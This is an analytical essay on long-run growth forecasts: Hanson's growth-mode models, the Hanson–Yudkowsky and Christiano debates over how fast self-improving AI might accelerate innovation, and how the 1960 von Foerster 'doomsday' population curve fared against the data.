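Hanson uses 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BCE. Most come from the economist Bradford De Long. Roodman credits Hanson with being the first to study output instead of population over such a long period.

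De Long relied on one author's forty-year-old speculations for the time before 10,000 BCE. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates of population, about 10,000 people in two million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. With some four million people alive in 10,000 BCE, these figures imply that population doubled about every 220,000 years in the first period and every 250,000 in the second. The two rates are similar partly because Hanson dated the half-million figure to the middle of its possible range, which runs from 1,000,000 to 500,000 BCE. Using the earliest date would mean that growth slowed by almost half between the two periods, while using the latest would mean that it sped up by more than half.

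Hanson adds an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains. Over the last 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brain doubled about 16 times, or once every 34 million years.

### Two ways to combine the modes

Hanson's simpler model adds the modes together. Each has a starting size A and a doubling time D, so total output after t years is A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + …. A fast mode can start tiny and still overtake a slow one. In the more complicated model, explained below, the modes can help or displace each other.

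| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, second model | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The sum of growth modes differs from the data by 1.8 percent on average. The best hyperbolic curve differs by 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004, but it has fewer adjustable parameters, so this comparison alone does not show that growth sped up in steps.

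If the modes are simply added together, a new mode takes a little over six of its own doublings to grow from a tenth of the economy to nine tenths. For farming, that is about 5,500 years. If the industrial mode, which doubles every 15 years, had directly followed farming, it would have taken over in less than a century, which is much too abrupt to fit the data. An intermediate mode that doubles every 58 years spreads the change over about four centuries. Hanson finds this mode hard to interpret and suspects that its only role is to slow the transition.

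The second model therefore lets the speed of each transition vary. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. When a is 1, this is the simple sum. When a is above 1, the modes are substitutes, so the new one displaces the old and the switch is sharper. When a is below 1, they are complements that make each other more productive, and the switch is more gradual.

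The overall growth rate is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). That weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 6.3/a doublings of the new mode. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the switch to farming, which gives fewer than three doublings, or about 2,400 years. He estimates it at 0.094 for the switch to industry, which gives 67 doublings, or about 430 years. By this measure, the industrial transition began around 1800 and will end in the 2230s.

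The farming transition took more years than the industrial one but was far more abrupt relative to the era before it. It lasted about a hundredth of the time the hunting economy took to double, while the industrial transition lasted almost half the time the farming economy took to double. Hanson finds this difference plausible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry gave farmers better tools.

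Hanson prefers the CES model, which fits only slightly better than the sum, with an average error of 1.7 percent and the same number of adjustable values. But in this model, the 15-year doubling time is only halfway to a six-year one, so the growth rate should have kept rising after 2000, but world output took nineteen years to double.

### From years to weeks

Hanson estimates the next jump by assuming it will speed up growth about as much as an earlier jump did. The table shows the resulting estimates for both models, leaving aside the 58-year mode for now.

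| Earlier jump | Speed-up, simple sum | 15 years divided by it | Speed-up, CES model | 6.3 years divided by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 148 times | 5 weeks | 152 times | 2 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 267 times | 3 weeks | 246 times | 1 week |
| Farming to industry | 57 times | 14 weeks | 144 times | 2 weeks |

Hanson's published forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks comes from the CES model. It is shorter than the three to fourteen weeks in the middle of the table mainly because it starts from a six-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached. The six-year figure also makes the last jump look larger, which brings the three speed-ups closer in size. Hanson calls the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but much of the precision depends on the six-year figure.

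The 2008 article has a similar problem. It applies speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to a 15-year doubling time and gets a week to a month, but the correct result is about three weeks to three months. A six-year doubling time would give about a week to a month.

With the 58-year mode restored, the simple sum also allows for much slower future growth. The switch from farming to industry then becomes two smaller jumps in the growth rate, of about 15 times and 4 times. If the next jump resembled one of those, the economy would double every one to four years. That would still be faster than any growth in the record, but far slower than doubling every few weeks. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the industrial revolution counts as one jump or two.

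Hanson's estimate of how fast the economy will double has changed a good deal over the years. His original announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of a later version has the economy doubling in days. In a recent summary quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects it to double "every few months or faster".

Even this range may be too narrow, because it rests on only three speed-ups. If they are random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95 percent range for the next speed-up runs from about 3 times to about 6,000 times. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, the next doubling time would then be anywhere from a day to five years. If animal brains are left out, only two speed-ups remain, and the same calculation puts almost no limit on the next one.

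### When the next jump would come

Like the 2008 article, the paper dates the next jump by assuming that industry will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode. In the CES model, the farming and hunting modes give 1976 and 1996, which had both passed when Hanson wrote, and animal brains give 2072. The simple sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Counting only the growth of the leading mode itself gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

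Hanson also tested the models using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicts that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES model predicts only 22-fold growth because it puts the switch to industry forty years too late, in 2060. Its estimate of the new doubling time is still almost identical to the one from the full data. Hanson concludes that the models predict growth rates better than dates.

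The forecast is impressively close for a whole century, but the industrial transition was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the models could follow a jump in growth that had already begun. A harder test would be to predict the transition from data ending in 1600, when there was much less sign of it.

Hanson expects little warning of the next jump. In one of his examples, the world growth rate in 2041 is 6 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (4.24 percent instead of 4 percent, say), which few people would notice. But by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

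Earlier signs of a new mode might appear outside the overall growth figures, because the mode should already be growing at its own faster pace on a small scale before it takes over. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Computer hardware, which doubled every year or two for decades, might similarly be seen as a sign of the next mode. However, Hanson says that fast-growing parts of the economy almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them, so most such signs would be false alarms.

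### How confident Hanson is

The abstract of the later version says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. The magazine article sounds bolder, opening with Hanson's expectation of a change more dramatic than the industrial revolution. Hanson later said this was put "a bit too boldly" and quoted a draft that said only that such a change "may" happen. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of their blog exchanges, he describes long-term trends as suggestive, "but not strongly so".

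Hanson estimates the chance of a break in the series at a quarter to a half, so he says a break would bring him "only one or two bits of surprise", about as much as a coin landing heads once or twice in a row. This leaves a probability of a half to three quarters that the series will continue roughly as before, which is a lot of confidence to place in so few cases.

### Brains, people and output

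The series also switches measures, from the size of the largest brain to population and then to economic output. Hanson acknowledges that brain size is not directly comparable with the other two. The largest brain is a record held by one species, while population and output are world totals. He includes brain size because an economy like ours could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a large brain. That reason is sensible in hindsight, but an observer 300 million years ago would have had no reason to track brains rather than another trait, such as wings.

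Leaving out brains hardly changes how fast the next era would grow, since the other two speed-ups in the simple sum still give doubling times of three and fourteen weeks. It changes the estimated timing more, because the only date in the CES model's main count that has not already passed is the one based on brains.

The change from population to output is easier to defend, because population was a reasonable guide to output until modern economies turned much of their gains into higher incomes. But the choice still affects the result. Even when world population growth peaked in 1968, the rate implied a doubling only every 33 years, so the last speed-up was at most about 26-fold when measured in people.

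Whether hunting was a single mode is also uncertain. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admits that the data on animals, hunters and early farmers are "pretty poor". His model implies that human behaviour did not undergo a separate revolution around 50,000 years ago, as many archaeologists once believed it did. He cites newer finds as support, including stone spear points in South Africa 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

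These finds suggest that farming had deep roots. Hanson now describes growth as speeding up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until 5,000 years ago, about as gradually as it later did with industry. But in the CES model, the switch to farming took about 2,400 years and was much sharper than the switch to industry. Evidence for a slow change therefore supports his broader idea but counts against the model behind the one-to-two-week forecast.

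### Why the pattern might continue

A new mode may become possible only once the economy is large or dense enough. If so, each mode creates the conditions for the next, which would explain why nobody adopted the faster mode earlier. Hanson does not know which features mattered, but in *The Growth Groove Game* he guesses that early humans became better at passing on new behaviour, that farmers could share improvements as seeds and animals, and that industry grew out of networks of experts.

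If those guesses are right, the jumps do have something important in common, since each made useful discoveries easier to spread. AI would fit this pattern well. In Hanson's 2008 scenario, a company trains a few machine workers and copies the best, so that training the rest costs no more than a software update. He also argues that only a change affecting nearly everything could speed up growth so much, and a change to human labour is the obvious candidate because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. This is a more persuasive argument for another jump than the dates are, although Yudkowsky would say that the argument then rests on the causes and the old growth rates add little.

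The series is a weaker argument for a jump to doubling times of weeks. In the paper, Hanson says it is hard to see in much detail how the economy could grow so fast. He cites his earlier model of machine workers, in which doubling times might fall to a year or so "or even much less". *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who called the growth forecast "the single craziest claim" in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* and thought the arguments for it "astoundingly weak".

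Hanson replies that earlier jumps would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. Saint-Andre (2004), in *Phase Shifts*, imagines telling a hunter-gatherer that output could double every 900 years instead of every 225,000. The reply is a good answer to someone who rejects the forecast only because it sounds absurd, but it does not address Caplan's complaint about the arguments. Many predictions that sounded absurd also never came true.

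Hanson's main defence is that past jumps are "some of the few concrete guides" to what another one might be like. One reader of the debate went further and called growth rates the best hard data available. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, asks of a related model why anyone should expect a regular series after just two transitions. The forecaster Ege Erdil answers that nobody can simply assume present growth will continue forever either, so any forecast needs some model. Erdil is right, and two large accelerations are a good reason to take a third seriously. But even if growth rates are the best data available, two accelerations are too few to show whether the next doubling time would be weeks or years.

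## The case from the whole history of life

People had much the same brains before and after the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky's argument from the history of life starts from this fact and asks what kind of process does the inventing. In outline:

1. People with nearly the same kind of brain produced all the technology on record.
2. Over the history of life, new processes of design appeared, first natural selection and much later human thought. Each sped up innovation enormously.
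3. A trend measured while one process was at work shows what that process can do. The trend may break when another process takes over.
4. A machine that could redesign its own thinking would be another new process.
5. The human record therefore sets no upper limit on how fast such machines could innovate.

This conclusion removes an objection to very fast change but doesn't show that change will be fast. Yudkowsky's argument for fast change also depends on machines being better or quicker designers than people.

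### Designers and what they design

Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) argues that the things natural selection produces, such as cats, usually do not change how selection works. Sex was an exception because it let selection combine useful genes from different parents. In Yudkowsky's view, such exceptions are so rare and powerful that biologists divide the history of life by them.

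Writing and science are the human exceptions because they improved how people think, though they left the brain itself unchanged. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, did not start reasoning perfectly by it. Yudkowsky also suggests telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment, to see how much science depends on the human brain.

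| Designer | What it improves | What stays mostly fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Bodies and brains | Mutation, reproduction and selection |
| Human thought | Tools and ideas | The human brain |
| Self-improving AI | Tools, ideas and its own way of thinking | The laws of physics |

In Hanson's simpler model, though, the economy's doubling time fell from 230,000 years to 15, a speed-up of about 15,000 times, without any new kind of brain. More people, better tools and better institutions can evidently speed up growth a great deal. This is evidence against the view that only a new kind of designer brings enormous change, but it doesn't show that a new kind of designer would bring less change.

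The second premise rests largely on the contrast between the 768 generations a mutation takes to spread and a programmer's day. The first figure matches a standard approximation in genetics, in which a helpful mutation takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N when it gives an advantage of s. With N at 100,000 and s at 0.03, the formula gives about 768 generations. That is about 30 years for fruit flies breeding every two weeks, and about 19,000 years for people with 25 years between generations, which is longer than people have been farming.

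The comparison somewhat overstates the programmer's advantage. Selection can spread many mutations at once, and a programmer's daily output depends on languages and machines that other people spent decades building. The "complex order" that Yudkowsky wants to count also has no agreed unit. But a programmer can design hundreds of parts that work together in less time than a fly takes to breed once, and reasonable corrections are unlikely to reverse that result.

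### What the believer got wrong

The sceptic in *Surprised by Brains*, an essay in the Hanson and Yudkowsky book, has better arguments than the eight-billion-year forecast suggests. The sceptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without building anything like a cell. Humans have ribosomes, which make proteins, only inside their own cells, so they can't use them to build things. The sceptic therefore expects humans to "run around on the grassy plains in really optimized patterns" until they fall over. The sceptic also argues that chimpanzees share 95 percent of human genes, so they ought to be 95 percent as good at trading ideas.

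In each objection, the sceptic assumes that brains would have to work the way natural selection does. The believer answers that brains will find some other way of making things, but can't say what it is. When asked why brains should be so fast, the believer says "abstraction" but struggles to explain how anyone could learn about a design without testing it. The sceptic concludes that the believer is treating brains as magic fairy dust.

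The believer is right that brains will be much faster, but still badly underestimates them. The boldest forecast in the dialogue is that, a billion years from now, brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. People managed this within a few million years of the first stone tools. So even an observer who saw that a new process had arrived and tried hard not to be timid had no idea how fast it would go.

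The parable therefore works against confident forecasts of every kind. It shows that a sensible-sounding objection can fail because nobody has yet imagined the way around it. But anyone defending a bad idea can also say "they'll think of a way", so that reply doesn't help us distinguish objections that will fail from objections that are right.

### When the causes change

Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* argues that a trend should not be extended past a change in the causes that produced it. In 2008 he accepted extending Moore's law to 2015, since human engineers would still be designing the chips, but he objected to extending it past the point where machines did the designing.

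The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended a steady trend in computing power far past the level of the human brain. On one of his graphs, a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, later a thousand, and later still a billion. Yudkowsky asked him whether the old pace still made sense once minds with a billion times as much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep Moore's law going. On this view, the trend is taken as given, and superintelligence arrives in time to maintain it.

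Yudkowsky thinks this is backwards, because chips improve through engineers' work, not through the passage of time. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks a mind could in principle run a million times faster than a human brain. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in eighteen months it could do one and a half million years of thinking about the next chip.

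One objection is that chips also get harder to improve. One reader pointed out that computers already help design chips, but that this has not shortened the doubling time. Perhaps each generation needs more machine intelligence just to keep up the old pace.

Yudkowsky's answer can be written as an equation. Suppose a fixed number of engineers, thinking at a fixed speed, make chip speed C grow exponentially, so that dC/dt = gC. If the same engineers ran on the chips, as in his 36-month example, they would do C times as much thinking each year, and the equation would become the hyperbolic dC/dt = gC². Growth would stay exponential only if a given amount of thinking added the same amount to C however fast chips already were. But then human engineers would have produced linear growth instead of the exponential growth that occurred.

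In reality the number of engineers was not fixed, because chip companies kept hiring more. If total engineering effort grew in proportion to C^a, the equation for engineers running on chips becomes dC/dt = gC^(2−a). Yudkowsky notes that Intel's investment grew exponentially but more slowly than computing power. This puts a between 0 and 1, so growth would still accelerate, though less sharply than with a fixed number of engineers.

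A more serious problem is that the equation includes only thinking time. Factories take time to build and experiments take time to run, and a faster mind has to wait for both. If a new chip took twelve months of thinking and six months of building, infinitely fast thinkers would still need six months instead of eighteen. Yudkowsky accepts that physical delays matter, but he claims only that the pace would be faster than before, and a threefold speed-up would be enough for that.

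The old trend would then be a lower limit, though even this depends on assumptions about the machines' goals. Another reader suggested that companies improve chips because they have competitors, and that an AI with no rivals might use the same chips for a hundred years.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky compares his rule to an argument that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship they called the Phillips curve. It seemed to mean that governments could create more jobs by accepting more inflation.

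The data came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect rising prices and plan for them. The curve shifted, and the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. Lucas concluded that a forecast of a new policy's effects should start from things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

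Yudkowsky compares Moore's law to the Phillips curve. Both regularities were real and well measured, but Moore's law depended on the speed of human thought and the Phillips curve on the old expectations about inflation, neither of which changed in the data.

The comparison is good, but it supports only part of Yudkowsky's case. Lucas's argument shows that an old relationship can fail when its causes change, but not which direction the new one will take. Predicting that requires a theory of the causes, so the dispute depends on whether the theory is good. Such theories can be wrong too, and Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

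### Hanson's complaint about untested ideas

Hanson thinks it is much too easy to invent new concepts. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, he compares this to explaining the empty regions of distant space with a new kind of matter, which one would want to find or make nearby before trusting the explanation. He wants concepts such as "optimization" and "self-improvement" to be shown to work on familiar cases before they are applied to machine minds. In *Vet Abstractions* he calls this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

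Hanson also tried to run such a test. If new processes of design matter most, growth should have jumped most when natural selection and human culture began, less with cells, sex, writing and science, and less again with ordinary inventions. He lists five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. He finds that perhaps two fit the group with cells and sex, and none fit the group with natural selection and culture. The jumps that came with humans, farming and industry look similar in size, although the theory predicts a far larger jump with humans. Farming is a particular problem for the theory, since few early farmers could write and their writing did little to improve their crops.

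Yudkowsky replied that growth rates are the wrong measure. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves will replace the old ones and there will be fewer wolves, even though selection has produced a better hunter. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, which fossils rarely show. He also denied that ordinary inventions must have small effects. His example was many-celled animals, which changed the world without changing how selection works.

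These are reasonable points about biology, but they make the theory very hard to test. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the design process to speed things up if past changes of that kind didn't coincide with past speed-ups. Yudkowsky replied that he uses his theory only to answer easy questions, such as whether rabbit fossils will turn up in rocks from before the first animals. Whether engineers who think a million times faster would make quicker progress is arguably just as easy, but he would need much better evidence for his theory to predict whether one machine would overtake the world within weeks.

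Yudkowsky then asked Hanson how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before it existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. So his standard can fail in the kind of case under discussion. But that doesn't make untested ideas more reliable, and those observers might have had no good forecast available.

Hanson's caution also had a drawback. He preferred to analyse software copies of scanned human brains because a great deal is known about how human minds behave, but that knowledge made the scenario easier to analyse, not more likely. In 2016 the AI writer J. Storrs Hall, commenting on Luke Muehlhauser's blog, agreed with Hanson that no AI was likely to improve itself explosively. But Hall thought it very shaky to assume, as Hanson's book *The Age of Em* does, that such copies were likely this century and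 AI was not. AI has since advanced a great deal, and nobody has copied a human brain.

### Would the leap from apes to humans happen again?

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, and human brains are about four times as large by volume. Yet only humans have science and cities. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this contrast as the usual evidence for expecting AI to improve in a sudden leap. If a modest change to an ape's brain made so much difference, a modest change to a machine might too.

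The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). In the central passage, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that chimpanzees' ancestors did not survive by doing science or building technology, so selection did little to make them good at either. Simple changes might have made them much better at both, but selection did not favour those changes until they happened to help with survival. Human ancestors then improved quickly.

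AI developers, by contrast, want useful machines from the beginning. They should find the simple improvements early, leaving few to arrive all at once. The machine equivalent of a chimpanzee would already be good at some valuable work.

This is a strong objection to the ape comparison, and it doesn't depend on developers being cleverer than evolution. A reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argued that even a process as crude as natural selection would produce steady gains in usefulness if it selected for usefulness throughout. The post itself raises doubt about whether people will try every simple but powerful change. If they overlook an important one for years, its discovery could still cause a leap.

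Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2021. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are of little use because their abilities are too narrow. Building the first nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no animal evolved to do any of them. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping stone and outwitting rivals, but turned out to be general enough to build power stations too. On this view, usefulness can rise very sharply once a mind becomes general enough, whatever its makers were aiming at. But Yudkowsky accepted that the path should look at least somewhat different when people are trying to build general minds.

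He had made a related argument in the 2008 debate. Human skill at a job such as biological research depends on many mental abilities working together, so expecting a machine to have that skill and nothing else would be like expecting a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

Events since then have favoured Christiano on this point. AI systems became useful for writing, programming and many other tasks, and were commercially valuable for a long time, while they were still plainly worse than people at many things. This doesn't rule out a sharp rise later, but it weakens the idea that machines would be nearly useless until they were nearly as capable as people.

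Christiano's objection is also narrow. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how abrupt the change would be, and both expect it to break the trend of the last two centuries. The 2021 exchange discusses his point that gradual improvement would bring large effects sooner, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". *Takeoff Speeds* predicts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Either doubling would be far faster than any in the economic record.

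Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes the comparison on different grounds. People who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, often argue that evolution built human minds that then improved far faster than evolution could improve them. Pope thinks the human jump had a special cause, the language and culture that let people keep much of the learning that other animals lose when they die. Even at one lesson a second, twenty years of learning would add up to more than 600 million lessons lost for each generation of selection.

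AI training adjusts a model's internal numbers directly, and the trained model keeps what it has learned. Nothing in ordinary training corresponds to the death of the cat in Yudkowsky's essay, so there is no comparable waste whose removal could produce a second jump.

Pope's explanation fits well with Yudkowsky's account of why animal brains mattered so little before humans. It is a good reason not to expect a leap in the middle of training just because human ancestors had one. It is less damaging to the five-step argument, which depends on AI being a different kind of designer rather than on AI repeating what happened to apes. A mind that is easy to copy, speed up and edit would be a different kind of designer. Pope also accepts that progress could become very fast in other ways, such as through AI systems doing AI research.

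### Direction, speed and date

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to explain what would settle the question of speed. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of new splits that each split causes is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

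Each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Fermi understood neutrons, so he could predict that after one more pull the count would keep climbing. Anyone with only the graph would have expected it to level off again. At a k of 1.0006 the count doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that come out late. If it had reached the same k without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Knowing that k was above 1 was therefore enough to predict that the count would keep rising, but predicting how fast also required knowing about the late neutrons.

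For a self-improving machine, the equivalent of k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Nobody can calculate it. If returns fall off fast enough, a machine could get stuck even if it were an entirely new kind of designer, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". Chess provides some evidence for this, since each further step up in playing strength takes several times as much computing power if the program stays the same. But better programs can play more strongly with less computing power. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power.

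Yudkowsky's other evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, as it might have if each improvement in brains were far harder than the last. This is only mild evidence, because it comes from one lineage and there is no good measure of how large each step was. It suggests that brains did not reach a limit at the human level, which would have been a strange coincidence anyway.

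If machines can do the work of engineers and researchers much faster, innovation should speed up. That claim is fairly well supported, and the steadiness of past growth is a weak reason to doubt it. But the argument gives almost no guide to the size of the speedup. Yudkowsky's description of a typical case allows the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence to last "months or years, or days or seconds". Hanson doubts the shorter end of that range. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, he points out that economies contain many things that speed each other up, and that these loops usually produce ordinary exponential growth. A runaway loop would have to be much stronger than everything slowing it down.

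Yudkowsky made one prediction about the path to human-level AI that people can now check. In December 2008 he wrote that researchers might push a machine smoothly up to average human ability with little help from the machine itself. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and said it would count against him to some degree. AI has improved more or less in that way for most of the years since. This is evidence against his picture of a sudden jump from well below human level, but not against his claim that faster designers would bring faster progress.

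The history of life is even less useful for predicting when transformative intelligence will arrive. Someone who saw the first animal brains and recognised a new process of design would have been right about their importance, but the first city was still more than 500 million years away. Yudkowsky gives the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people would like to know but probably can't.

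## How the growth curves have fared against the data

Most of the forecasts described so far concern future dates and cannot be checked yet, but one accelerating curve has now reached its date. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the actual population at around 8.3 billion.

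### The 1960 forecast

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois suggested that people are different because they can talk to each other and work together. A larger human population could then protect itself better against nature, live better and grow faster, which means B is greater than 0 in the equation used earlier.

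They tested the idea against 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that looked like copies of another. Their best fit puts B at about 1.01, very close to the value Kremer later found. On this curve, there are 1.9 billion people when 100 years remain before the population becomes infinite, 3.7 billion when 50 remain and 7.4 billion when 25 remain. Each doubling therefore takes half the remaining time. The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7 percent.

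The predicted date was 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. That falls in the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The margin of error runs until 2032, but the prediction can already be rejected because population is growing by only about 1 percent a year.

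The article also claimed that the date was very stable, and that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This stability depends on which population estimates one uses. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to newer estimates running from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The steep curve of 1960 fits them only from about 1700. A much slower curve fits the earlier period and reaches infinity in 3130, so on these estimates Elizabeth I would have been wrong by about 1,100 years.

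AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar exercise for world output. Growth in the first five centuries CE implies infinite output sometime between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies it in about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies it in the late twentieth century. These dates are surprisingly close together for such crude data, but a spread of four centuries is too wide to help forecast what will happen in this century.

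### How long the curve held

The table compares the 1960 curve with what happened.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.8% | 1.3% |
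| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.8 billion | 16% | 1.0% |

Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure from the curve to 1960. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the gap became evident from the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve stayed fairly accurate until about 1993.

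Much of the disagreement comes from whether people compare the curve with total population or with the growth rate. In the 1960s population grew faster than the curve and rose above it. The actual growth rate fell below the curve's in the mid-1970s, but population stayed above the curve for another twenty years, so anyone who checked only the total would have learned very late that the trend had ended. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, although growth had by then been too slow for the curve for about a decade.

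The curve was also more accurate than other forecasts for a while. Raymond Pearl and others had assumed that population would level off at a ceiling set by the Earth's resources. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, population passed each ceiling they predicted. Conventional forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s were also repeatedly too low. In 1975 a forecaster who chose a method by its track record could reasonably have picked this curve, even though it predicted that population would become infinite.

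Curves for output have done no better. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* calculates that the 1960 method, applied to world output from AD 1 to 1973, would have predicted infinite output on 23 July 2005. Hanson's best hyperbolic curve gave 2004. Roodman's median of 2047 comes from a better method, but also from data that include the slowdown. The predicted date has moved later as the data have grown longer, which makes the 2047 estimate less reassuring.

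### Falling birth rates

The forecast failed because people had fewer children. The connection between population size and growth began to weaken in the mid-1960s, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), a news report that links to economist Javier Birchenall's 2026 *Science* article looking back at the forecast. By the 1980s, women in developed countries were having too few children to replace the parents' generation. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) reports an analysis finding that this is now probably true of the whole world.

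TechSpot adds that including United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens Kremer's link between population and growth. Those years are a tiny part of his million-year record, but they strongly influence the result because their populations are by far the largest.

Demographers had doubted the curve from the start. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* describes a 1961 letter to *Science* in which the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most demographers took the article for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and his colleagues answered that human populations do not behave like fruit flies, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help with the equations. Coale was right about the theory, but for some fifteen years the physicist's curve was more accurate than the demographers' forecasts.

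Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies to Birchenall that von Foerster and his coauthors did not believe their own forecast. Rocha knew von Foerster and discussed the original article with him. In Rocha's account, von Foerster expected something to limit population, and his larger point was that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt. TIME also reported, soon after the article appeared, that von Foerster did not really expect infinite numbers of people.

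The article's text supports only part of this. It does call for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady, as a thermostat does temperature, by cutting the average family to just above two children. But the authors thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and would get harder every year. They also predicted, with what they called considerable confidence, that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They seem to have expected that somebody would have to act. Instead, families became smaller mostly because parents wanted fewer children, a possibility Cohen says von Foerster left out.

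Rocha is right that the forecast was conditional, since the article's subtitle includes the words "if it grows as it has grown". But the close fit to two thousand years of data didn't show whether that condition would hold. Yakovenko's newer curve, which peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of going to infinity, may soon have the same problem, because the population is already around that level and still growing.

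### Turning money into researchers

In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, Scott Alexander explains why the acceleration stopped, and his explanation also suggests how it could start again. He credits most of the ideas to Christiano.

In Alexander's account, the feedback loop between population and ideas broke around 1960, when extra output stopped producing extra people. Machines could still do much of the work that extra people would have done, but "tractors can't invent things". The world economy's doubling time, which had been shrinking for thousands of years, therefore stopped shrinking. Societies could still turn money into research by sending more people to college, but that works far less reliably than the old loop.

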